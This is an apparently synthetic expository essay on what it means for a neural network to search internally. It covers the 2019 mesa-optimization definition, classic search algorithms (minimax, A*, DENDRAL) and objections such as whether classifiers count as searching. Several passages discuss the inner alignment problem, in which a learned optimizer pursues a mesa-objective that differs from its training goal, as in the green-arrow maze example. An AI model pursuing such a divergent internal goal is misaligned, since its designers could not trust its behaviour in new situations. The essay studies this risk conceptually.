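# Generate-and-evaluate definitions of internal search in neural networks

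## What does it mean to say that a neural network searches?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs are good. The procedure does not specify how the network should produce those outputs. A network might do well because it has learned many rules of thumb, or because each time it runs, it generates several options, scores them and returns the best. "Internal search" usually means the second process, carried out inside the network's own computation. It is hard to tell whether a given network searches, partly because networks are difficult to interpret and partly because researchers disagree about what counts as search.

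### One run of a small network

Suppose a network labels photographs as cat, dog or bird, and receives each photograph as two numbers. For one photograph these are 2 and 1. The first layer has two units, each of which returns zero if its result is negative. The first unit subtracts the second number from the first and gets 1. The second adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and gets 2. These intermediate outputs are the network's activations. The last layer uses them to compute a raw score, or logit, for each label. The cat logit is twice the first activation plus the second, which is 4. The bird logit is twice the second minus the first, which is 3, and the dog logit is the first minus the second, which is −1. An operation named argmax then returns the label with the highest logit, which is cat. The logits also convert into probabilities in the same order, about 73% for cat, 27% for bird and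 under 1% for dog.

One such run from input to output is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so an easy photograph and a hard one get the same number of steps. A language model works the same way on a much larger scale, with a logit for every word or piece of a word that could come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, as a stack of layers that all read from one shared list of numbers and add their results to it. If a language model lays out options before it answers, that list should contain some trace of them.

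Researchers can't tell what an activation represents just by looking at it, so they rely heavily on probes and interventions. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read one piece of information from the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes of the form *l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations, *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights for answer *k*, and the probe chooses the answer with the highest *l*ₖ. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may ignore what a probe finds, the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the fact in question, and a powerful enough probe can score well on noise.

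An intervention changes activations in the middle of a run to see whether the output changes. Ablation removes activations. Setting the first unit of the toy network to zero lowers the cat score to 2 and raises the bird score to 4, so the label changes from cat to bird. Patching replaces activations with values from another run. A second photograph, with inputs 1 and 4, gives the second unit a value of 4. Putting that value into the original run gives bird a score of 7 and cat a score of 6, so the label again changes to bird. Each result shows that the changed unit affects the answer. An unchanged output would show less, since a network can carry the same information along two routes.

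### The definition of 2019

The best-known definition of internal search comes from an AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

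The search space is a collection of things the system could select. The paper lists outputs, policies, plans and strategies, "or similar", so an element can be as small as a single label or as large as a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The definition doesn't specify how many elements the system must examine, whether it must examine them one at a time, or what it takes for a network to contain an element.

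A system that searches for high-scoring candidates selects its output by score. The word "internally" means that the system does this search as it runs. Training also involves a search, through possible weights, but the training procedure carries it out on the network. Hubinger and colleagues therefore call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word that they gloss as "below", the counterpart of "meta". A mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a particular kind of algorithm, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

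The requirement that the objective be explicitly represented is the most important part of the definition and the least explained. Without it, any object would count as an optimizer, because every object perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever the object in fact does and 0 to anything else. The paper makes this point with bricks and bottle caps. The requirement excludes bricks because nothing inside a brick computes such a function. But the paper offers no test for whether an objective is explicit in a network's activations. It concedes that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this, together with the poor tools then available for looking inside networks, would make it hard to judge whether a given model was one.

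The mesa-objective is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its possible outputs. The base objective is the criterion that training used to choose among possible networks. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good results, not one that a programmer wrote down.

### Why look inside?

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against defining an optimizer by what it achieves, an easier approach that several people had tried. Under one such definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. The cap keeps far more water in the bottle than there would otherwise be, but it is only a rigid object of a convenient shape. The designer, who wanted the water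 to stay in, did the optimizing earlier.

Filan admitted that a defender could avoid this counterexample by counting something as an optimizer only where that is the simplest way to describe it. So he gave another example, his liver, which is a complicated organ. Without it he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything it could do differently that would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. He wanted a definition that one could check from an algorithm's source code, partly because such a definition should help people avoid running systems that turn out to be optimizers. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

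Hubinger and colleagues reused the bottle cap example and applied the same reasoning to neural networks. They write that training has optimized an image classifier to make few errors, but that such classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". This seems right, though it is less certain than the conclusion about bottle caps. The toy network above scores each of three labels and returns the one with the highest score, which satisfies the definition when read literally (the triviality objection).

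Evan Hubinger gave further reasons in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A model's behaviour in training cannot show whether it pursues an internal objective or gets the same results with a collection of heuristics, and the two kinds of model may behave differently in new situations. Hubinger's example is a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, a capable model might head for the exit or for the arrow, and its training record does not show which it would do.

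The maze example supports a bit less than Hubinger wants. It shows that behaviour *on the training mazes* is not enough, but moving the arrow is also a behavioural test, and it works. The example also contrasts two possible goals, whereas the definition has to separate models with a goal from models without one. Hubinger gives a stronger reason for an internal definition in the same interview, which is that he wants to predict how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training favours some internal arrangements over others, particularly simple ones, so the question has no clear answer until someone says what an optimizer looks like on the inside. The 2019 paper makes an argument of this kind. A general procedure for solving mazes takes fewer words to describe than a full list of turns through a long maze, so a training process with a strong enough bias towards short programs might arrive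 at the procedure even if it used only one maze.

### A network with the search built in

For a concrete case of a network that qualifies, the paper points to TreeQN, a system for playing video games that Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built with a search tree as part of its wiring. Its first layers turn the screen into a list of numbers, *z*. For every available action, a learned transition function then computes a new list, *z*′, meant to describe the situation after that action, and a learned reward function predicts the immediate reward. The network repeats this from each predicted situation down to a fixed depth. Two actions and a depth of two give four possible sequences. One shared value function scores the situations it reaches, and the scores travel back up the tree. In the simplest version the rule is

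*Q*(*z*, *a*) = *r*(*z*, *a*) + γ max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the predicted reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and at the bottom of the tree the value function's score stands in for the maximum. Say that going left earns nothing at once but opens a continuation worth 5, and going right earns 1 and opens a continuation worth 2. With no discount, left comes to 5 and right to 3, and the agent goes left.

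The parts of a search are easy to identify in TreeQN. The candidates are action sequences, which the system represents and could select or reject. The reward and value functions together form the evaluator, which scores the candidates, and a maximum operation selects among them. All of this happens within one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer by design and suggest that a sufficiently expressive ordinary network might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

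Even TreeQN departs from the diagram. The version that Farquhar and colleagues trained replaces the maximum with a weighted average, so that training can adjust every branch. Poor branches get less weight, but the network never discards one. The predicted situation *z*′ also doesn't have to describe a real future. Farquhar and colleagues tried adding a training term that pulled the predicted situations towards the ones that actually followed, but it did not improve performance. They note that TreeQN can equally be seen as a standard network with some of its layers replaced by an unusual repeating structure. We know that TreeQN has candidates because its designers built them in, but in a network that learned its own arrangement, researchers would first have to find them.

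### From one sentence to three steps

Researchers looking for search in a trained network needed a definition closer to a checklist. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024), which studies a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets, defines search as "generating multiple possible partial or complete plans", judging each by its likely outcome, and choosing the one that scores best. Researchers can look for each of these three steps in the network's activations. The definition now requires several plans, each a sequence of future actions, so a single output label no longer qualifies. But the evaluation can be rough, relying on heuristics or a partial model, and the network need not predict an exact future position.

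Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read its future actions from its activations and if changing those activations changes the actions to match. A network with only one plan could pass that test. Bush and colleagues use a different three-part criterion for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This criterion doesn't require plans to compete with each other. The difference between planning and search is one reason to be careful with headline conclusions about Sokoban networks. A 2024 conclusion was a low-confidence "no explicit search", while *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described a planning-like algorithm.

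Removing the Sokoban setting leaves the generate-and-evaluate definition, under which a system searches if it internally produces candidates, scores them against an objective and selects by score.

### Why anyone wants to know

Only a system with an internal objective can have the wrong one. A bundle of maze-solving heuristics may fail in an unfamiliar maze, but it has no aim that could differ from its designers' aim. A mesa-optimizer does, and if its mesa-objective is to reach the green arrow, it will use its maze-solving skill to get there instead of to the exit. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem, which arises only for models that are optimizers in their sense. Their argument depends on the inner search setting the direction for the whole network. *An Oversight in Risks from Learned Optimization*,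 a LessWrong post, objects that a search might just as well be one intermediate step in processing an input. Its objective would then be as limited as that of the optimization routines programmers use to predict how proteins fold, and would tell us little about what the network as a whole is aiming at.

The 2019 paper has a reservation, given in a footnote. Its ultimate concern is a system that consistently pushes towards some unsafe goal. The paper assumes that search provides enough structure to expect coherent goals. It calls this assumption reasonable but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals. A network might therefore steer consistently towards a bad outcome without ever generating a candidate, or search without pursuing any stable goal.

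## Where does the idea of generating and testing candidates come from?

Programmers wrote AI programs with generators, evaluators and selection rules decades before anyone looked for these parts in a neural network. Each part is easy to see in the older programs, which also show how small a search can get before it is doubtful that the program is searching at all.

### A test and a generator

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, developed the idea partly as an account of human thought. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how someone performs a task and explain the processes they use. Newell and Simon came to see a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. You have a problem if you have the test but your generator doesn't immediately produce a candidate that passes. This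 also answers a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is, because you can have a test for a solution before you can produce one. For example, it is easy to check whether a chess position is checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves.

The simplest method of this kind is generate-and-test. For example, someone who doesn't know the three-digit code to a padlock can start at 000, pull the shackle, and move on to the next code until one works. The candidates are the thousand possible codes, and the method takes the first one that passes, without comparing codes with each other. This differs from the modern definition, which requires scoring the candidates and selecting the best. One can score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, but then "selects the best" only means "stops when something works".

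Generators vary in quality. To solve 5*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 15, a poor generator tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reaches the answer, 4, on its fifth attempt. A better one subtracts 2*x* from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3. Each step removes a difference between the equation and the form "*x* = a number", and no step produces a wrong answer. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, through a tree with only one branch at each point. Since such a program never has an alternative, it is hard to say what it selects.

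Most problems offer several options at each step. Ten options at each of six steps give a million possible sequences, so a program needs some way to decide which to try. In the general method that Newell and Simon called heuristic search, the program builds and modifies partial solutions, using rough knowledge of the problem (heuristics) to choose what to work on next.

### Minimax

A chess program can't wait for a move that passes a test, because most moves neither win nor lose on the spot. It has to compare them. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how. The program lists its legal moves, lists the opponent's replies to each, and scores every position that results. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so a move is worth only the lowest score among its replies. The program then plays the move whose lowest score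 is highest. If *f*(*i*, *j*) is the score after move *i* and reply *j*, it looks for

max over *i* of min over *j* of *f*(*i*, *j*).

Suppose the program has three moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The positions after move A are worth 3 and 12 to the program, those after B are worth 2 and 8, and those after C are worth 14 and 1. The worst cases are 3, 2 and 1, so the program plays A. Move C could lead to the best position, but only if the opponent blundered.

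Shannon's evaluator was a formula. It gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. It then subtracted the opponent's total. The coefficients were Shannon's rough summary of what chess players already believed.

The trouble is that the number of positions grows quickly with each move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give a billion. Shannon calculated that a machine evaluating one position per microsecond would take more than 16 minutes over each move and still play weakly. He compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions. So Shannon proposed a second function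 to decide which moves were worth exploring, with high values for checks, captures and attacks.

The order in which the program examines moves and replies can also save work. In the example, once the program has found that A guarantees 3, it can reject B after seeing the reply worth 2, without examining the reply worth 8. If it then looks first at the reply to C worth 1, it can reject C as well, having examined only four of the six positions. A program that examined C, then B, then A, with the replies in the order given above, would have to examine all six. This shortcut, known as alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the chosen move, but a good guess about which move is best lets the program finish sooner.

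### A*

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, worked out precisely how much a heuristic can save. Their algorithm, A*, finds the shortest route between two points, such as towns on a road map. For every town *n* that it has reached, it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the length of the best route to *n* so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. A* repeatedly takes the waiting town with the lowest total. If that town is the goal, it stops. Otherwise it expands the town, which means that it adds the neighbouring towns to the waiting list, with a new total for any that it can now reach by a shorter route.

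Suppose roads lead from the start to town A (4 km), town B (3 km) and town C (2 km). The goal is 4 km from A, and 7 km from B along a winding road. C leads only to D, which is 2 km from C and 9 km from the goal. The shortest route goes through A and is 8 km long.

Without geographic information, *h* is zero everywhere, and A* works outwards from the start, expanding all five towns before it settles on the goal. If *h* is instead the straight-line distance to the goal, which is 4 km from A, 4 km from B and 8 km from C, the totals are 8, 7 and 10, so A* tries B first and finds a 10 km route. A's total of 8 means that a shorter route may exist, so A* then expands A, finds the 8 km route and stops, having expanded three towns. If *h* were the exact road distance to the goal, B's total would be 10 and C's would be higher still, so A* would expand only the start and A.

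Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest route as long as *h* never overestimates. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no road is shorter. An estimate that is sometimes too high may save more work but could miss the shortest route. The objective is a short finished route, while the total *f* is a forecast that the algorithm uses to choose where to look next.

Monte Carlo tree search, a later method for games, similarly explores some moves more than others. On each trial it follows moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. It estimates that position's value with a learned evaluator or by playing random moves to the end of the game, then includes the result in the running average for each move along the way. After many trials it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

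| Method | Candidate | Generator | Evaluator | Selection rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | A complete answer | Any procedure that lists answers | A yes-or-no test | Take the first to pass | An answer passes |
| Minimax | A move and its continuations | The rules of the game | A formula that scores positions | Highest worst case | No positions remain at the chosen depth |
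| A* | A partial route | The roads out of each town | Distance so far plus estimate | Lowest total | The selected route ends at the goal |
| Monte Carlo tree search | A move and its continuations | The rules of the game | Average result over trials | Most-tried move | The budget of trials runs out |

### When knowledge replaces search

Exact distances to the goal make A* fast, but Hart and colleagues point out that finding them may be the main problem. A program that has these distances has in effect already found the routes. It still scores the towns next to the one it is in, but the comparison never corrects a mistake. A list that gives the next town for every town could replace the comparison.

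Shannon described the same range for chess. In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, about 10¹²⁰ variations in all. With an exact evaluator, which would return +1 for a won position, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, it would need to look only one move ahead. Such an evaluator exists for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, and engineers had built a machine that used it. The chess machine could also look up the right move in a "dictionary" of about 10⁴³ positions.

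All of these machines would play perfect chess. Under any definition, the one that calculates every line is searching and the one with the dictionary is not. The machine with the exact evaluator is harder to classify. It scores about thirty moves and plays the highest-scoring one, as the toy network did with its three labels.

Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence. A system searches when it doesn't know enough to go straight to the answer. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters rarely examined more than a hundred. Newell and Simon thought the grandmasters relied instead on about 50,000 memorized patterns.

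DENDRAL, a program for identifying molecules that Stanford researchers began in 1965, was a practical test of this trade-off. A mass spectrometer breaks a substance into fragments and sorts them by mass, and a chemist has to infer which molecule would break up that way. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, call the program's method plan-generate-test. The planner derives from the data which groups of atoms the molecule must or must not contain. The generator lists every arrangement of the atoms that meets these constraints exactly once. A testing program named PREDICTOR then simulates how each candidate would break up and ranks the candidates by how well their predicted fragments match the measured ones.

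In one demonstration of the generator, the user entered the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and a set of conditions, including that the molecule contained no methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). The program returned 47 structures, when ideally it would have returned one. Lindsay and colleagues observe that with perfect planning and an exhaustive generator, no wrong candidates would reach the tester. They say planning can't be perfect because some tests work only on a complete structure and others take too much computation to run on many candidates.

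In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg credit DENDRAL's success more to its detailed knowledge of chemistry than to its reasoning method. Relying on that knowledge limited the program to a narrow range of problems. They distinguish the range of problems a program can attempt from the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them, and remark that experts are usually specialists.

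### Campbell and blind variation

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a much broader theory, that creative thought works as evolution does, by blind variation and selective retention. In this theory, the mind produces many variations and keeps the ones that work. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* treats this as the same mechanism as Newell and Simon's generate-and-test. But Principia Cybernetica Web explains elsewhere that "blind" means the generator has no foresight, at the lowest level, about what will succeed. DENDRAL's planner seems to work in the opposite way.

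Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue that a process can meet a requirement by luck, by selection or by prior guidance, and that guidance is itself either luck or the product of earlier selection. A grandmaster's ability to spot a good move would then come from a great deal of past trial and error. The same could be true of a trained network's abilities, since training tries out changes to the weights and keeps what works. But selection during training wouldn't make the network itself a searcher under the 2019 definition.

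Campbell called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", in a passage quoted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*. Cziko admits that some ways of stating the theory may make it true by definition. Bickhard and Campbell apply it even to gravel on a road, which passing tyres knock about until it comes to rest at the edge, where no tyre disturbs it. The stones' positions vary and the roadside retains them, but like Filan's bottle cap, the road computes no score.

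Gabora (2013) raises a different objection to the theory, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch changes the standards by which the artist judges the next, so one can't treat the sketches as a single generation and select among them. A defender might reply that some deeper standard stays the same throughout, but would then have to say what it is. The objection also applies to the generate-and-evaluate definition, which assumes that all candidates have scores on one scale.

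### What the programmer supplied

In Shannon's chess program, one subprogram lists the legal moves, another scores a position, and a master program makes each move in turn, compares its score with the best so far and keeps the better move. The program represents a move as three numbers, which give the square a piece leaves, the square it enters and the new piece if a pawn promotes. Anyone with access to the machine's memory could find the move under consideration, or change the evaluator without changing the rest of the program. Shannon noted that changing a few coefficients would very easily alter the machine's style of play.

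*Tree search* (1973), a set of programming notes from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, contains an even plainer separation. It has a general search function, and the programmer supplies three small functions for the problem at hand. The first lists the positions that can follow the current one, the second checks whether the search can end at a position, and the third checks whether a position is hopeless. The search function contains an explicit loop that applies it to each following position in turn until it finds one that doesn't fail.

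Nothing in a network's trained weights labels an activation as a move, a score or the best option so far. An ordinary network also has no loop, although successive layers could in principle carry out successive rounds of generating and testing.

Anyone who applies the definition to such a network therefore assumes that it represents its candidates separately, in a form that researchers can recognise. In DENDRAL, the planner, the generator and the tester all worked on the same diagrams of atoms and bonds, which Lindsay and colleagues call the glue of the system. Training doesn't require a neural network to have a shared format like this.

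The definition also assumes a boundary between producing options and judging them, which depends partly on how someone organises a program. A chemist could put the rule against methyl groups in DENDRAL's generator, so that the program never builds structures containing them, or in its tester, so that the program builds many and rejects them. The same structures would survive either way, but the chemist can tell which version is running by reading the code. A researcher who finds no rejected candidates in a trained network can't tell from its output whether the network never produced any or the probes missed them.

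## Does every classifier that picks its highest score count as searching?

The triviality objection is that the generate-and-evaluate definition, read literally, includes image classifiers, although hardly anyone would say that they search. A classifier fits the definition because the labels that don't get the highest score count as rejected candidates.

Take a last layer that receives two activations, *h* = (2, 1), and has two weights for each label: (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −1) for bird. To score a label, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the results. Cat gets 2, dog gets 1 and bird gets 2 − 1 = 1, so the network returns cat. In general, a classifier with input *x* returns

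argmax over *y* of *s*(*x*, *y*),

where *s*(*x*, *y*) is the logit for label *y*. The labels are the candidates, the logits are their scores, and the argmax selects. This is a harder case than the brick, because the scores 2, 1 and 1 exist as activations. If a researcher raises the bird score to 3, the network returns bird.

Researchers had written classifiers in this form long before the 2019 definition. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) defines an "energy" *E*(*Y*, *X*) that is low when answer *Y* fits input *X*, and the model returns the answer with the lowest energy. If energy is minus the logit, the three labels have energies of −2, −1 and −1, and the model again returns cat. In tutorial slides, LeCun (2006) described this step as "Search for the Y that minimizes the energy within a set". LeCun and colleagues also distinguish the energy, which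 the model minimizes when it answers, from the loss, which training minimizes. This looks a lot like the distinction between a mesa-objective and a base objective, so a literal reader could conclude that every classifier is a mesa-optimizer with its logits as the mesa-objective.

Hubinger and colleagues clearly didn't intend to count every such classifier as searching, since they exempted image classifiers in general. NicholasKees and janus (2022) share this intuition in *Searching for Search*. They observe that a classifier takes in a huge variety of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer to a single prediction. "There seems to be a sense", they write, that this isn't the kind of optimization people worry about. This describes the intuition fairly but doesn't give a criterion for what counts as search.

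### Attention heads

The same pattern occurs deeper inside a network. Transformers move information between words with components called attention heads. For the word it is processing, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each word it can draw on, another list called a key. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score for that word, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the words in those proportions.

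Suppose an attention head is processing "it" in "The cat dropped the ball because it was slippery", and the query is (1, 2). If the keys are (1, 1) for "ball", (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "dropped", the scores are 3, 2 and 0. If we ignore the other words, the softmax gives "ball" about 71% of the weight, "cat" 26% and "dropped" the rest. We can call the keys candidates, the query the criterion, and the softmax a soft selection. This reading has a precedent in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) proposed attention as a way for a translation model to "(soft-)search" the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word.

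A rule that excluded attention because softmax never rejects anything would also exclude TreeQN, the standard example of a network that searches. The trained version of TreeQN, like attention, uses a weighted average instead of a maximum.

A large chess transformer described below has 16 layers of 8 attention heads and reads 79 symbols, so it performs about 10,000 of these soft searches in one forward pass. Even a single ReLU unit picks the higher of two options, since it outputs the larger of its input and zero. If all of this counts as search, every modern network searches, and calling a network a searcher doesn't distinguish it from the others.

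### Attempts to exclude the classifier

The location of the argmax is a weak basis for deciding whether a classifier searches internally. Even if the network only produces scores and a line of code outside it takes the argmax, a programmer could add the argmax as a final layer without changing anything the network has learned. This test also makes the answer depend on what people do with the scores. LeCun and colleagues point out that a model of this kind can pick one answer, rank all the answers, or give probabilities to a human decision maker. If a doctor reads the probabilities from a diagnostic network, the network does the same computation even though nobody takes an argmax. The test wouldn't exclude attention heads, where the selection happens inside the network.

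Requiring a search to build its candidates would exclude classifiers, whose labels are fixed before they receive an image, but it would also exclude opening a padlock by trying codes from a printed list, which is surely a search. DENDRAL would qualify because it assembled its molecules from atoms. Attention heads would also qualify because they compute new keys from every input, though it's doubtful that they search.

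A more promising idea is that the classifier lacks a common evaluator. Its cat weights detect cats, its dog weights detect dogs, and the network only compares the results. By contrast, Shannon's chess program applied one formula to every position. So perhaps a search must apply the same evaluator to every candidate.

The trouble is that anyone can rewrite a classifier so that it appears to do this. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define the energy of an image *x* paired with a label *y* as

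*E*(*x*, *y*) = −*f*(*x*)[*y*],

where *f*(*x*)[*y*] is the logit for that label. The label has become an input, and a single function now scores every pair, though the network itself is unchanged. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which concerns a small model for ranking written reasoning, restates the same identity. In the toy example, the function takes the photograph and "cat" and returns −2, or the photograph and "dog" and returns −1.

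Writing a classifier's label as an input seems like mere relabelling. On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger about a badly written maze program. Its variable my_utility favours long paths, but its my_maximizer actually minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the negative of the one named in the code, and that a researcher who could see the names but not the implementation would misidentify that objective. By the same standard, a network doesn't gain a shared evaluator just because the label is written as an input.

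To work, the repair must also require that the network run the same mechanism on a representation of each candidate. An intervention could test this. The toy classifier fails, as it should, because changing its cat weights changes only the cat score. Shannon's program passes, because changing the value of a queen affects every position where one side has more queens. But an attention head also passes, because it compares the same query with every key.

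A network that really searches might also fail this test. NicholasKees and janus note that a transformer's layers don't share weights, so if its search needed an evaluator at several successive stages, it would have to learn a separate copy for each. It's unclear how similar the copies would have to be to count as one evaluator. A transformer does apply each layer's weights at every position in its input, so it could use one evaluator on several candidates in parallel, but it doesn't have to arrange them that way.

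Grathwohl and colleagues unintentionally illustrate what the formula leaves out. They wanted a classifier that could also generate images, which meant finding images with low energy. Since nobody can score every possible image, their method starts from a random one and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little noise each time. This takes many steps, each requiring a calculation through the network, whereas finding the best label for an image takes one forward pass and a comparison of a few numbers. Both tasks minimize energies defined by the same logits, but only generating images looks much like a search.

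That suggests amending the definition to require a large space of candidates. Hubinger spoke on AXRP of a model that looks over "some large space of things", and LeCun and colleagues make a similar distinction for practical reasons. A model can compute the energy of every possible answer and pick the lowest if there are few of them, but it needs a special procedure if there are too many, as with all English sentences or all ways of labelling the pixels of an image. But trying all thousand codes on a padlock is still a search, and LeCun calls the small case "exhaustive search", so a small space can't be enough to rule out search.

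A size requirement also admits some very simple networks. Suppose a network gives photographs 100 yes-or-no tags, such as "outdoors" or "contains a dog", each with its own score. If a combination's score is the sum of its tags' scores, the best combination contains exactly the tags with positive scores. Because the tags don't affect each other, the network can find the best of more than 10³⁰ combinations with 100 comparisons. NicholasKees and janus suggest counting the choice of one option from 2ᴺ as *N* bits of optimization, then asking where the bits come from. The tagger gets 100 bits, while choosing one of 30 chess moves gets about 5. Asking where the bits come from is more useful than counting them, since the tagger never represents any combination except the one it outputs. A defender could require the system to score at least some combinations individually, but that is another claim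 about mechanism.

### Three ways to choose a chess move

Another possible repair to the definition is to require that a search score its candidates by their predicted consequences. A chess program's score for a move is a forecast of how the game will go, but a classifier's logit for "cat" isn't a prediction of what will happen if the network outputs "cat".

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built three kinds of chess player that make this question easy to examine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained transformers to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million human games.

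| Player | Input to the network | Output | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move classifier | The position | A probability for each of 1,968 possible moves | Highest probability |
| Action-value player | The position and one legal move | Predicted chance of winning after the move | Highest chance |
| Next-position player | The position after one legal move | Opponent's predicted chance of winning | Lowest chance |

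Suppose there are three legal moves. The move classifier might give them probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. The action-value player might predict winning chances of 52%, 61% and 40% for itself, and the next-position player might predict 48%, 39% and 60% for the opponent. All three players choose the second move. The move classifier needs one forward pass, while the others need one for every legal move, typically about 30.

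The move classifier has the same form as an image classifier, and its scores are guesses about which move Stockfish would pick, not forecasts of a result. The action-value player does forecast a result, so it seems to meet the requirement that scores predict consequences. But an action-value network's arithmetic needn't differ from a classifier's, because it can output the values of all its actions at once, with one set of weights for each action. If we rename the toy classifier's labels from cat, dog and bird to left, right and wait, and read its scores of 2, 1 and 1 as predicted points, it becomes an action-value network with the same weights. So if search requires predicted consequences, whether a network searches depends on how we interpret its scores.

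A defender could require the system to work out the situation each candidate leads to and score that. The next-position player does this by applying the rules of chess to each legal move and running the network on the resulting board, which is Shannon's method with only one move of look-ahead. One evaluator scores newly built candidates by their consequences, so I see no good reason to deny that the complete player searches, if only slightly. But the search belongs to the program around the network, because ordinary code applies the rules and runs the loop, while the network receives one board at a time.

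Ruoss and colleagues call all of these players searchless because none of them explores sequences of future moves as a conventional engine does. *Beyond Search-Imitation: Prior-Directed Exploration for Searchless Chess* (2026) uses the same label. The label is sensible for chess programmers, but it describes the code around a network. Ruoss and colleagues raise the possibility that a transformer could learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search across its layers.

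The players' results don't help to tell which of them search, either. In a comparison of small networks, the action-value player solved 83% of chess puzzles, the next-position player 78% and the move classifier 66%. But the action-value player had nearly thirty times as much training data as the others, since every legal move in a position gives it another example. A test with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the extra data explained its lead.

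Picking the highest score doesn't require a plan either. In overwhelmingly won positions, several moves can tie for the action-value player's top score. Ruoss and colleagues found that the player might then switch between ways of winning, sometimes risking a draw or even a loss because it never completed any of them. They had to add a check that uses Stockfish in such positions.

The requirement that scores predict consequences also excludes some ordinary searches. A program that looks for the lowest-energy shape of a protein needn't predict what will happen if it prints a particular shape. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* distinguishes pursuing a goal in the outside world from running an optimization as part of a task, and tentatively suggests that only one of them is dangerous. Checking whether scores predict consequences may help to identify systems that pursue outside goals,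 but it doesn't show whether a system is searching.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responded to the 2019 definition by dividing optimization differently, into selection and control. He describes selection as a process that can try any option in a space, get feedback on it and try another, where only the final choice matters. The simulated annealing algorithm, for example, constructs a candidate, scores it and tries again, finding better candidates over many rounds. A control process has only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by its sensors, can't go back to test another route, and changes its later options with every adjustment.

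The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski wasn't convinced that it should leave control out. A guided missile might have an explicit objective and track its target with a simple model of the world, but it isn't an optimizer under the definition if it computes its course from formulas. Chess programs involve both control and selection, since each move is an irreversible step in one game and the program chooses it by comparing many possibilities.

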